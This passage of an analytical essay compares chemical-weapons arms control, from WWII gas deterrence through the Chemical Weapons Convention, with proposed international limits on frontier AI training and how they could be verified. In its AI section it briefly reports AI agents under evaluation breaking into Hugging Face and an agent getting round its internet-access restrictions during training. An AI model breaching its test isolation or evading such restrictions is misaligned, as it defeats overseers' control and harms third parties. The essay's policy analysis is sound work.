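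30 > 25 + 40q,

which means only if q is below 0.125, or one in eight.

| Believed chance (q) | Expected cost of the reply | Expected result of using gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | +5 |
| 0.1 | 29 | +1 |
| 0.125 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | −15 |
| 1 | 65 | −35 |

A government that sees a one-half chance that the enemy has nerve agents will not attack. If the enemy has none, the false belief has prevented an attack that would have benefited the government.

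If the mustard reply alone did 35 in harm, attacking would leave the government 5 worse off even if it were sure that the enemy had no nerve agents, so the false belief would make no difference. The belief would also make no difference if the mustard reply did 25 in harm, as before, but the gain from attacking were 70, because the attack would be worthwhile even if a nerve-agent reply were certain and brought the total harm to 65. The belief changes the decision only when the gain is larger than the harm from the reply everyone expects, but smaller than the combined harm from that reply and the suspected one.

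From 1943 onwards, the threat of Allied mustard gas was probably enough to deter Germany, in which case Ambros's warning made no difference. The Normandy landings are the hardest case to judge, because Germany might have gained so much by using gas on the beaches.

The calculation uses what a government believes about its enemy's stocks, not the actual stocks. A government that is sure its enemy has no nerve agents expects to gain 5, but loses 35 if it is wrong. This was roughly the Allies' position, since they did not know about tabun. Actual stocks matter a great deal once a gas war begins. Before then, they can deter an enemy only by influencing what it believes, as factories, captured shells and public threats also do. Roosevelt's 1942 threat could therefore have worked even though the United States could not yet carry it out quickly.

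The example also assumes that the enemy is certain to reply. If the chance of a reply is r, using gas is worthwhile when 30 is greater than r times (25 + 40q). When q is one half, r must be below two thirds. Hitler reportedly thought that Britain and the United States would tolerate gas against the Soviet army, which amounts to guessing that r was low. Churchill tried to raise r by publicly promising to retaliate on the Soviet Union's behalf.

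### What the Protocol added

The Geneva Protocol may have done very little to prevent the use of gas. Germany broke many other treaties. Churchill ignored the Protocol in July 1944, and his advisers had other grounds for refusing him. The United States and Japan were not parties, yet they did not use gas on each other either. Earlier law had also failed. Friedrich and colleagues describe how governments in the First World War overrode the pre-war limits on gas and how lawyers later looked for loopholes, such as the claim that the rules did not cover gas released from fixed positions.

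The Protocol closed that kind of loophole by banning the use of poisonous gases however an army delivered them. This probably made it useful as a limit both sides recognized. In September 1939 Britain could ask Germany to confirm an existing treaty, which was much easier than negotiating a new limit with an enemy.

The Protocol could also calm suspicions about preparations. In July 1941 the Soviet Union announced that it had captured a German manual on gas warfare and claimed that Germany was about to use gas. The German news agency replied that the manual was for training, which the Protocol allowed, and warned that Germany would respond if the Soviets used the discovery as an excuse to start using gas. Legro notes that Germany was eager to deny any immediate plan. If the treaty had banned possession of gas, the manual would have looked like evidence of a violation.

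Price and Tannenwald's further claim, that the law gave armies a reason not to prepare, is only partly convincing. According to SIPRI, most European governments joined the Protocol and prepared for chemical warfare anyway. During the war the Allies found gas weapons from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Greece. The treaty did not stop states from making gas, but it may have helped to keep gas out of ordinary military plans, so that using it always required a special decision by the highest leaders. However, Kleber and Birdsell trace American neglect of gas mainly to officers' lack of faith in the weapon since the First World War, when many American commanders were reluctant to use it even though their allies used it every day.

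The Geneva Protocol probably made it easier for governments already reluctant to use gas to coordinate their restraint. Little evidence suggests that it created that reluctance, at least in Germany, or that it would have stopped a government that saw a large advantage in using gas and no danger of retaliation.

### Whether the stocks helped

Kleber and Birdsell argue that American preparations were probably worth the effort. If the Allies had been less ready, Germany might have used gas on Omaha Beach, and Japan might have spread mustard gas at landing sites in New Guinea and the Philippines or sent suicide aircraft with gas against the fleet off Okinawa. This argument is hard to dismiss because the victims of gas in Ethiopia and China had little means to retaliate.

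But it compares an armed United States with an unarmed one facing the same enemies, so it doesn't show that everyone was safer than they would have been if nobody had gas. Without stocks, neither Churchill in 1944 nor Marshall in 1945 could have asked for a gas attack. Kleber and Birdsell also admit that the Allies could have given up a large part of their preparations if they had known what Germany and Japan intended.

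The stocks also caused accidents, each of which could have been mistaken for an attack. Mustard gas escaped at Bari and Anzio, and in April 1945 an accident at a German depot contaminated the countryside for 20 kilometres around. The German high command recommended telling the Allies where the remaining stocks were, but Hitler refused. Threats of retaliation made such mistakes more dangerous. The British Chiefs of Staff disliked Churchill's promise to Stalin partly because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so a false report might have committed Britain to a gas war.

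These risks were easier to manage because an enemy could not destroy most of a country's gas stock in a surprise attack. A government that suspected an attack could therefore wait and still retaliate. Ochsner thought the Soviets might use gas in the autumn of 1941 and again in the summer of 1942, and Germany waited both times. If waiting had meant losing the ability to retaliate, the same suspicions would have been much more dangerous.

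The kind of preparation mattered too. Masks and protective clothing reduce what an enemy can gain from using gas first, and they cannot leak or explode. Gas in distant depots supports a threat to retaliate slowly. Gas kept near the front allows faster retaliation, but gas stored this way killed people at Bari. Good protection and a modest, credible stock of gas would probably have deterred Germany about as well as the much larger quantities the Allies made.

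## What unrestricted development led to after 1945

After Germany surrendered, the Allies no longer needed gas to deter it, but the Geneva Protocol did not require them to destroy their stocks or stop their research. They sank much of the older gas at sea and kept what they had learned about nerve agents. Over the next four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union together built up several times as much nerve agent as Germany had made, and other countries acquired it too. A treaty banning the development of chemical weapons opened for signature only in 1993, nearly seventy years after the Geneva Protocol banned their use.

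### What the Allies captured

According to the Science History Institute, the German air force tried and failed to destroy the Dyhernfurth plant to keep it from the Red Army. Soviet troops found the tabun factory and the smaller sarin plant, and shipped the machinery home. According to Ouvry, the Soviets rebuilt the plants at Stalingrad.

The Western Allies took many of Germany's filled chemical weapons. Smart records that more than 40,000 tabun bombs of 250 kilograms each went to the United States between 1945 and 1947, along with about 750 tabun shells and more than 21,000 mustard bombs. Britain took about 71,000 tabun bombs. British and American officials also tracked down many of the German chemists who understood the weapons, including Schrader, and used their knowledge.

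The chemists' knowledge may have been more useful than the factory. The United States captured no plant, yet it was making sarin by 1953. Accounts published after the Soviet collapse usually date full-scale Soviet sarin production to 1959. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union also had a devastated country to rebuild, and dates for a secret programme are never very reliable.

### The Cold War programmes

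By early 1946 the US Chemical Warfare Service had shrunk almost to its pre-war size, and its new head, General Waitt, had to argue for its future. He claimed that Germany had "amassed more than a quarter of a million tons of toxic gas". German production records show 69,500 tonnes for the whole war, so he was either including the weight of the shells and bombs or badly wrong. In 1949 he reported that the Soviet Union was ahead in gas stocks and working factories. He may have been right about the older gases, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. After the Korean War, a later head of the service said openly that "thanks to Joe Stalin, we are back in business."

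The Americans began building a sarin complex in 1950, split between Muscle Shoals in Alabama and Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado. It started production in 1953 and stopped in 1957 because the army had as much sarin as it wanted. One standard weapon was a 1,000-pound cluster bomb holding 76 bomblets, each with 2.6 pounds of sarin.

By then, British chemists at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) had discovered a family of extremely poisonous compounds while looking for new insecticides, as Schrader had. Britain told the United States about them in 1953, and the Americans chose one, VX, for development. Smart estimates that VX is two to three times as toxic as sarin when inhaled and a thousand times as toxic on the skin, so a mask alone no longer gave much protection. A factory at Newport, Indiana, made VX during the 1960s. ICI had briefly sold one of the related compounds to farmers, so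 a ban on weapons research would probably not have prevented this discovery, just as it would not have prevented Schrader's.

Britain built only a pilot plant for nerve agents, at Nancekuke in Cornwall, which made roughly 20 tonnes of sarin in the mid-1950s. In 1956 the government decided to give up offensive chemical weapons, largely to save money.

The Soviet Union went furthest in developing nerve agents. After sarin it produced soman and its own version of VX, and from the 1970s its chemists developed another group, the Novichoks. Russia later declared a stock of 39,965 tonnes of war gas, according to Paul Walker's chapter in Friedrich and colleagues. About 7,500 tonnes were at two sites that stored mainly lewisite, and most of the rest was nerve agent. So Russia alone probably had more than twice as much nerve agent as Germany produced during the war. The United States declared 28,577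 tonnes of war gas, including a lot of mustard gas.

Neither superpower used these weapons on the other. During the Korean War, some American officers wanted to use mustard and phosgene to offset the enemy's greater numbers, but the government kept to its policy of using gas only in retaliation.

### Gas in the sea

The Allies had to dispose of hundreds of thousands of tonnes of captured munitions, and sinking them was quick and cheap. In Operation Davy Jones Locker, the Americans loaded German gas weapons onto ships and sank them in the North Sea. In 1948 they also dumped their own stockpile of lewisite at sea. Britain kept its captured tabun bombs in Wales for almost a decade, then sank them in the Atlantic north-west of Ireland in 1955 and 1956.

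Nobody has a dependable total for the gas munitions dumped at sea. A common estimate for the Baltic, where the Soviet Union did most of the dumping, is about 40,000 tonnes, but this includes the metal casings. Tabun breaks down fairly quickly once it leaks into water, but mustard gas can last for decades because a crust forms around it in the cold. Fishermen have been burned after hauling up lumps of it in their nets.

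### Tests on soldiers

On 6 May 1953, scientists at Porton Down put 200 milligrams of sarin on a piece of flannel attached to the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old serviceman. He had volunteered for 15 shillings and a three-day pass, and meant to spend the money on an engagement ring. Within half an hour he was drenched in sweat and had lost his hearing. He fell unconscious and died despite an injection of atropine.

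According to the Science History Institute, the Home Secretary advised the coroner to hold the inquest in private for national security reasons. A second inquest, in 2004, found that Maddison had been "unlawfully killed", and his family received £100,000. Ulf Schmidt, the historian who advised that inquest, found no evidence that anyone had told Maddison or the other volunteers what the experiments were for.

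Porton Down had used more than 18,000 people in tests by the end of the 1950s. Maddison's death is the only one known, though others became ill and one fell into a coma. In the United States, more than 6,000 soldiers took part in a programme that tested about 250 chemicals between 1955 and 1975. Smart writes that the programme's consent procedure ensured they were true volunteers. He was the official historian of the army command responsible for chemical defence, so his claim needs some independent support.

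These injuries came from preparing for a gas war that never took place. A rule limited to use in war did not cover them.

### Later users

Several later holders of nerve agents used them. Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 but used mustard gas and tabun against Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 it attacked its own Kurdish citizens with gas at Halabja, killing several thousand. United Nations experts confirmed that Iraq had used gas in the war with Iran, but there was little international outcry. Iran started its own chemical weapons programme.

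In 1994 and 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. The sect had trained chemists and a great deal of money, but its sarin was impure and its large factory never worked properly. In August 2013 the Syrian army fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

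None of the people attacked in these cases could have retaliated with nerve agents. This fits the view that fear of retaliation was the main reason gas stocks went unused in the Second World War, and it counts against the idea that a general habit of restraint had taken hold.

### From banning use to banning development

Governments dealt with biological weapons first. The United States gave up its own in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

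| | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned | Banned by implication | Banned |
| Development, production, storage | Not covered | Banned | Banned |
| Declarations | None | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| International inspectors | None | None | Yes |

A party that suspects a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Because the convention had no inspectors, its ban on development did very little to restrain the Soviet programme.

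Talks on chemical weapons took much longer because the parties wanted inspection, which the Soviet Union resisted until 1987. Walker credits the shock of Halabja with pushing the talks forward. In 1990 the two superpowers signed an agreement to destroy most of their stocks. It never came into force, but both began to act on it. More than 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first two days in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997.

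Its verification system, from which some proposals for AI agreements borrow, has four main parts:

- **A definition by purpose.** The convention uses the general purpose criterion, so it covers even substances that nobody has invented yet. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the permitted purpose.
- **Lists for inspectors.** Chemicals with almost no civil use, such as sarin, are under the tightest control. Industry can make phosgene freely, but a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to be declared.
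- **Declarations and routine visits.** States must report their weapons, old weapons factories and relevant civil plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, watch the destruction of weapons and visit the civil plants.
- **Inspections on demand.** Any party can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory. No party is known to have done so, probably because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return.

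This largely answers the experts of 1922, who had said that nobody could restrict gases with growing peacetime uses. It answers them less well on research, because the convention bans developing weapons but allows states to make small amounts of nerve agent, up to a tonne at any time, to test masks and treatments.

### Destroying the declared stocks

In 1994 Walker joined an American visit to Shchuch'ye, one of seven Russian gas depots. It held about two million nerve-agent shells in decaying wood and metal sheds with bicycle padlocks on the doors. Many of the shells were small enough to fit in a briefcase, and Russia had no full inventory of its chemical weapons. Simply having these stocks had become a danger to Russia years before any of the shells went through a destruction plant.

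The stock figures below are Walker's, and those for India and South Korea are estimates. South Korea is so secretive that OPCW documents call it only "a State Party".

| State | Declared stock (tonnes) | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39,965 | 2017 |
| United States | 28,577 | 2023 |
| Syria | 1,308 | 2016, declared stock only |
| India | 1,056 | 2009 |
| South Korea | 605 | 2008 |
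| Libya | 26 | By 2015 |
| Albania | 16 | 2007 |
| Iraq | Unknown | 2018 |

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference, gives the official total as 72,304 tonnes, slightly more than the sum of these figures. The treaty's original deadline for destroying the stocks was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, and Russia, the United States and Libya all missed the later date. The United States was late partly because local people opposed burning the gas and Congress banned moving it between states, so the army had to build a plant at every depot.

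Still, SIPRI reports that the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023 and that the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties by December 2025. Few disarmament treaties have achieved nearly as much. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not parties.

### Known and alleged breaches

A party's declared stocks may not be all it holds. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 but did not declare about three tonnes of mustard gas in munitions, which came to light only after Gaddafi's fall in 2011. Walker calls this the first known case of a party deliberately hiding a stock from the inspectors.

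Syria hid much more. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) points out that the OPCW certified the destruction only of the chemicals the government had chosen to report, although some people claimed on social media that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Syrian forces also went on using gas. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

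Inspectors have had much better access since the Assad government fell in December 2024, but 19 of the 26 open questions about Syria's declaration remained unresolved in March 2026, and more than 100 sites might need a visit, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspection is hard even when the government cooperates. In January, a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which it had asked the authorities to leave in place, and found them gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

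Other searches went better. In May the OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). They include rockets of the type used at Ghouta, a UN official says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 munitions.

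The Russian case is more serious for the treaty, because Russia is a major power and denies any violation. It finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury, England, from a Novichok agent that Russia had never declared. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. In December 2025 an independent British inquiry found Russia responsible for her death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The parties had added Novichoks to the treaty's lists in 2019, although its definition of chemical weapons by purpose already covered them.

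The same definition would apply to the alleged fatal poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In February 2026 five European governments said that tests on samples from his body showed epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's head replied that any toxic chemical used to kill someone is legally a chemical weapon, whatever its origin, but he had not confirmed the poisoning.

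In Ukraine the dispute is mostly about CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Ukraine's own count is more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. OPCW laboratories found CS in battlefield samples several times, but they did not say who had used it. In November 2026, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero) called for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

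The OPCW's staff have standing authority to name perpetrators only in Syria, and member states would have to extend it. The staff also can't open an investigation into the alleged use of gas in Sudan on their own initiative. So the inspectors are good at counting and destroying what governments admit to, but they need those governments' permission to look into much of the rest.

### Did the ban on use help or delay the ban on development?

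Zanders argues, with some solid evidence, that the Protocol laid the foundations for the later conventions by making gas illegitimate. League committees worked out the definition by purpose while trying to solve problems left over from 1925. In 1987, ten years before the OPCW existed, the Protocol gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating reports of gas attacks. Its wording also helped define the use of gas as a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

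But the Protocol was in force the whole time, so it can't explain why the development bans came when they did. The United States gave up biological weapons when it decided it did not need them. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons when the Cold War was ending and both superpowers had old, leaking stocks they wanted to get rid of anyway. The Protocol's ban on use probably made the negotiations easier once governments had other reasons to negotiate.

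On the less favourable reading, a ban on use let governments feel they had dealt with gas while the weapons spread. VX, the Novichoks and the Iraqi and Syrian arsenals all date from the years when only use was illegal. Waiting to ban development did great harm if an earlier ban would have worked.

A ban on nerve agents probably would not have worked. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the Soviet Union would have ignored a ban without inspectors, and it was unwilling to accept intrusive inspection until the late 1980s. The best chance was probably in 1945, when the Allies held the world's only nerve-agent factory. They could have scrapped it and agreed not to work on nerve agents. But they already distrusted each other, Soviet and British chemists had come close to nerve agents or made them independently, and nobody seriously proposed such an agreement.

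Inspection was possible in principle, though. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make chemical weapons and let its Western European allies inspect its chemical plants, and it seems to have kept the promise. Unlike the Soviet Union, it had allies to protect it and wanted their trust.

The most lasting damage from the delay was probably that more people learned how to make nerve agents. Inspectors have now overseen the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of war gas, but they can't destroy the knowledge of how to make it. A ban in 1945 would have had to contain the work of a few dozen German chemists and a handful of researchers elsewhere. By 1993, several governments had trained people to make nerve agents, and a religious sect was about to try to make them.

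## Why proposed AI agreements limit development

The Geneva Protocol forbade governments to use gas but let them develop and store it. The leading proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI would do almost the reverse, stopping companies and governments from training more powerful systems while letting people keep using most existing ones. Supporters argue that once someone has built a dangerous enough system, a rule about its use may come too late. Such an agreement would depend on governments being able to check what others do in their data centres and laboratories.

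Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Both use specialised chips. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they take.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, probably the most detailed text of its kind. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

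Article I forbids each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build superintelligence. A government could not excuse itself by claiming it had been building something weaker. If a project breaks the draft's limits without permission, the parties are to assume its aim is superintelligence.

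The United States and China would lead the agreement and could each veto decisions. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The prohibition would have covered some models already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep running them, partly because the developers of many had published the weights and nobody could recall the copies. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving these models.

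The developer would have to show inspectors all the training code and data for a run in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The limits on chips are meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.) At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore secretly train a small model,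 but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it in their draft because better methods let developers get the same results from less computing. They cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. The table applies that rate to the draft's upper limit, assuming the same 16 chips throughout.

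| Years of further research | Compute to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model of today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 day |

At that rate, a limit on chips alone would work for only a few years before small, undeclared clusters could do what it was meant to prevent. The computing power needed would probably fall more slowly under an agreement, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but a single discovery could make it fall faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have been equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

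The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Where it bans a line of research outright, governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

### Enforcement and its costs

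In the Second World War, countries mainly tried to deter gas attacks by threatening to retaliate in kind. Such retaliation would make no sense under the draft, because a second superintelligence would only add to the danger from the first. The parties would have to stop a violator before it built a superintelligence. They would begin with measures such as sanctions, but Article XII also allows sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, even against countries that never joined.

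Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that governments could abuse. They think the danger justifies these drawbacks, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Many researchers therefore share the worry, but most of those surveyed gave a lower figure, and someone who thinks the chance is very small could reasonably find the plan's drawbacks too great.

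### Other ways to set limits and end them

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also propose acting before training begins. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. They would build some of the limits into the hardware, for example with chips that enforce a cap on FLOP or need a licence to run, though much of this hardware isn't ready. They aptly compare this approach to payroll tax, which employers withhold before anyone is paid, so that the tax office relies less on catching evaders later.

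The limits would also need some way to end. The November 2025 draft has no expiry date and might last for decades. The proposal suggests several conditions for lifting it, including a consensus among researchers that they know how to keep superintelligence under control. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions for ending it altogether.

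Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke recognises that, with a fixed end date, companies that expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race ahead.

Relaxing the limits after a period without serious AI accidents would have two problems. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Governments would also learn little from a good record with weaker systems about whether stronger ones were safe.

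The two plans differ most on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. The November 2025 draft requires twelve months' notice and would make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would make it much harder to leave in order to race, but a great power may refuse to sign a treaty that it can leave only by giving up its AI industry.

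### Why a rule on use might come too late

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a tabun shell harms nobody until someone fires it or it leaks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A rule that applied only to released systems would not have covered this incident, though stricter isolation during tests might have prevented it without any limit on training.

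The case for limiting training itself depends more on how hard it is to predict what a new model can do. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and some of its abilities become clear only after training. Scher and colleagues would rather ban models with dangerous capabilities than models above a certain size, but they see no reliable way to identify the dangerous ones in advance. They use compute as a rough substitute, so their rule would forbid many harmless models, possibly for decades, to stop a few dangerous ones.

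A trained model is also very easy to copy. A thief could use a stolen tabun bomb only once, and someone who learned the chemistry still needed a factory, which Aum Shinrikyo never got to work properly. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government. A limit on use would then have to bind everyone who might obtain a copy, including people unknown to the developer.

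The third argument is that AI can speed up AI development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these figures, so they are rough, but the increase is very large. If it continues, people will increasingly use each system to develop the next, and a government that wanted to slow development would have to restrict how people used existing models.

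Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for acting early. As long as no existing model is very dangerous, inspectors mainly have to look for large training runs. Once such a model exists, they also have to monitor how people use it, which is more intrusive and probably harder.

### Developers' pauses and government positions in 2026

Developers paused some training in 2026, mostly for short periods. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

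In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses show that a company can stop training when it has a strong enough reason. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and competition makes stopping harder. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said early in the year that they favoured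 slower progress but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

Governments were further from a binding limit. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The British government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier systems.

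The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scher and colleagues recommend such a hotline as an early step towards a treaty. But as of early October neither government had offered to limit training, and an incident channel can help rivals who don't intend to slow down.

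### What other countries could observe

The largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Smaller ones are much harder to find. These are the estimates in the notes to the November 2025 draft:

| Size of site, in H100 chips or the equivalent | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Very good |
| About 10,000 | Probably good |
| About 1,000 | Unclear |
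| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite poor |

The draft sets a limit of 16 chips but expresses confidence only in finding much larger clusters. It would rely on sales records, police powers and informants to locate the smaller ones. This might work reasonably well when a government honestly tries to find chips that its citizens have hidden, but much less well when the government is hiding them itself.

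New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did. Inspectors could therefore let a data centre run existing models but fit it with slow cables that made large-scale training impractical. A new training method that worked over slow connections would defeat this, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

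Research is much harder to observe. The experts at Washington in 1922 thought nobody could supervise research on new gases, and the same is nearly true of small AI experiments. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers that amount of computing "effectively undetectable".

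However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to find. A tabun factory was likewise easier to find than Schrader's laboratory. Unlike the size of a tabun factory, though, the computing needed for a given AI model shrinks every year.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, including interviews, embedded auditors, automated reviews of computer code and sting operations. Five, such as having national leaders tell their officials to comply, are not really verification. One of the more promising methods is to check training on monitored chips for unfamiliar techniques. A group that secretly discovered a better training method would want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors might recognise it as new. The check would fail if the group had a large secret data centre, which Scher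 considers the hardest problem.

The number of people needed for AI research makes limits on it somewhat easier to enforce. Leading AI companies had perhaps 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and a few hundred of them may have been critical to building the most advanced models. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Staff might also report a secret project. If AI systems came to do most of the research, such a project would need fewer people and so have fewer potential informants.

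### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about large projects. Their working paper, mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside AI chips that keep traces of what the chips have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
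- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Inspectors would have to establish that data centres do the work they declare, and that no large amount of computing goes undeclared. For example, if a data centre's declared jobs should have used only 60 percent of the electricity its chips consumed, inspectors would want to know what the chips did with the other 40 percent.

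Several imperfect checks can be much stronger than one. If each of the six had an even chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But their failures may not be independent. A government that hid a site full of older chips might defeat all three technical methods at once, because the chips would lack the security features and nobody could attach devices to them. Under the same assumptions, the three remaining methods, which rely on people and intelligence, would all miss the site one time in eight.

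Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they do not claim that anyone could detect small experiments. They also expect that violators could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined government.

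### Is AI development unverifiable?

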